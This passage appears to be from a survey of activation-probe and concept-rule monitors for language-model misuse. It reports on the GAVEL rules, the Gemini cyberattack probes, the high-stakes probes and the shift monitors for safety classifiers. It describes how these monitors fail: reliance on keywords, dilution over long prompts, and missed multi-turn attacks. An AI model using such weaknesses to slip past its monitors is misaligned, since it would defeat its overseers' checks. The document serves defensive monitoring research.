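On average, the rules detected 94% of misuse with 1% false alarms. GPT-4, given the same conversations as text but not the rule definitions, detected 92% with about 0.1% false alarms. The main advantage of the rules on plain misuse is therefore how little computation time they add. They added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes per token, or about 0.7%.

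The rules did less well on everyday conversations. They flagged 0.8% of chats from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, but 8.8% from UltraChat, which contains requests to an AI assistant. A classifier trained directly on the activations from misuse conversations flagged only 3% of UltraChat conversations, although it raised far more false alarms than the rules on the harmless chats about related subjects. Because misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, most alarms would be false if the rules flagged 8.8% of conversations.

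Some of these alarms may come from the rules themselves. The election rule only requires the model to write about electoral politics, so a neutral summary of an election result triggers it. A more accurate reader wouldn't fix this, because the list has no concept for propaganda.

### Scoring a rule by degrees

Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score, which lets an operator adjust how sensitive a rule is. For a rule that requires k concepts with probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, the score is their geometric mean:

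S = (P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₖ)^(1/k)

The readings of 0.93 and 0.91 from the extortion message give a score of 0.92. If the readings were 0.05 for "threat" and 0.95 for "payment", the score would be 0.22, while an ordinary average would be 0.50. The paper says that the score falls sharply when any required concept is missing, but the fall is smaller for longer rules. With two concepts at 0.95 and a third at 0.05, the score is still 0.36. Gödel logic, which takes the lowest value, would give 0.05.

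### Concepts from sparse features

In *ActivationReasoning* (2025), Helff, Härle and colleagues build rules on a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. To find the feature for "bridge", they compare tokens labelled as referring to a bridge with other tokens, and pick the feature whose average value differs most. A user can then write rules that derive new concepts, such as

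bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA ⇒ Golden Gate Bridge.

Some concepts need more than one feature. For "hate", for example, a small decision tree can detect slurs or demeaning stereotypes and exclude educational uses of the same words. Helff and colleagues also distinguish concepts that belong to individual tokens, such as "bridge", from those that emerge over a whole passage, such as sarcasm. For the second kind, they average the readings over the passage before applying a threshold.

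### Forbidden content instead of right reasons

The truck rule compares a label with the concepts that should support it. A conversation often has no such label, so the extortion rule describes content that the operator forbids. An alarm from this rule is not meant to explain why the model wrote the message, so nobody has to show that the "threat" activations caused the next word.

As with images, the concept readings and the rule must both be correct. A model summarising a news report about extortion may legitimately activate both concepts, much as a dog painted on a truck can produce a correct reading for ears. Spurious features also become a concern for the probe rather than the monitored model, because the probe may respond to a word or topic that merely accompanies the concept.

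### A probe for high-stakes conversations

Other studies use one probe for one broad concept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe to detect conversations in which a language model's output could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical problems. They trained it on examples written by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, and tested it on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations with users.

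The best probes reached an average AUC above 0.91. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

The paper recommends using the probe as a first filter, because it needs about a million times less compute than the larger language models. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model examines those with the least certain scores. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have partly learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. People also labelled a sample of the data, and their labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

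### Long prompts in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The paper's probes check the user's prompts, not the model's answers, for requests for help with cyberattacks.

The main difficulty was prompt length. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

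Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. If each of 900,000 tokens had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score by accident, about 59% of harmless prompts would trigger the alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe has learned to treat as important, and then take the highest average.

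| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 17.5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
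| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but required 22 times the resources. The chosen probe was still weak in other situations, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a Gemini model as a classifier. Sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

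### Keywords, topic, length and style

McKenzie and colleagues found direct evidence that their probe relies on keywords. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its classification changed when they removed the word "emergency". Some words could also make the probe miss a dangerous request, such as one that advocated "responsible money laundering", and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

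The researchers tried to keep the probe from relying on particular words. The first training examples GPT-4o wrote depended too heavily on such words, so they generated more varied ones and used a simple word-counting classifier to remove examples dominated by words such as "trivial". The remaining failures come from about 100 prompts the researchers wrote to challenge the probe, so these failures show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Editing a large random sample of conversations, as UNMASK does for text classifiers, would give a failure rate.

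The evidence for reliance on topic is less direct. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, had a larger gap, at 14.1% and 0.3%. Both may react to security vocabulary, but harmless and harmful security questions are also hard to tell apart. In the GAVEL experiments, the classifier trained on whole misuse categories flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while the phishing rule flagged none. This suggests that detecting concepts separately can reduce reliance on topic.

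Attack length has the largest measured effect. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. The two sets contained different requests, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, especially since other probes caught nearly all of the long attacks.

GAVEL's reader was trained on English texts, yet four of the rules detected between 86% and 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin, with at most 2% false alarms. This is evidence that the reader doesn't simply depend on English keywords. It could still rely on the style of GPT-4.1, which wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so it may work less well on scams written by people. Rules and concepts generated by GAVEL's automated tool detected 76% of phishing examples from an outside dataset, but Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for that test.

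### Monitors that watch for a shift

Two monitors from 2026 check whether a safety classifier, which labels text as safe or unsafe, still works as conditions change, but neither uses named concepts.

The monitor in Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares a safety classifier's latest scores with a stored set from normal use. For every score x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of the stored scores but only 65% of the latest 100 are at or below 0.2, the largest difference is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a threshold chosen on streams without a shift.

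The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts in the experiments, but most of these shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. Such a shift would trigger the alarm even if the classifier correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores, so Leong stresses that the figure doesn't measure how well the monitor detects lost accuracy. On varied production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the monitor was recalibrated.

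The monitor in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), by Sandoval and Topcu, comes closer to measuring accuracy. Probes read the safety classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The monitor raises an alarm when likely errors become more frequent than in normal traffic.

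Sandoval and Topcu tested it on the classifier Llama-Guard-3 by adding items from a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on, raising their share from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected all ten categories in every run, at a median share of 11.5%. At that rate, about 420 added items would have arrived before the alarm, which is too late for many individual cases. The same probes can also reverse individual verdicts, and in different tests this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

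An alarm from either monitor applies to a stream of traffic and doesn't identify the topic responsible. With Sandoval and Topcu's method, an operator learns whether the likely errors are missed harm or needless blocking, but has to read examples to discover that, say, a new payment scam is behind them. Recording how often each concept appears could narrow that search if the list of concepts includes the relevant ones.
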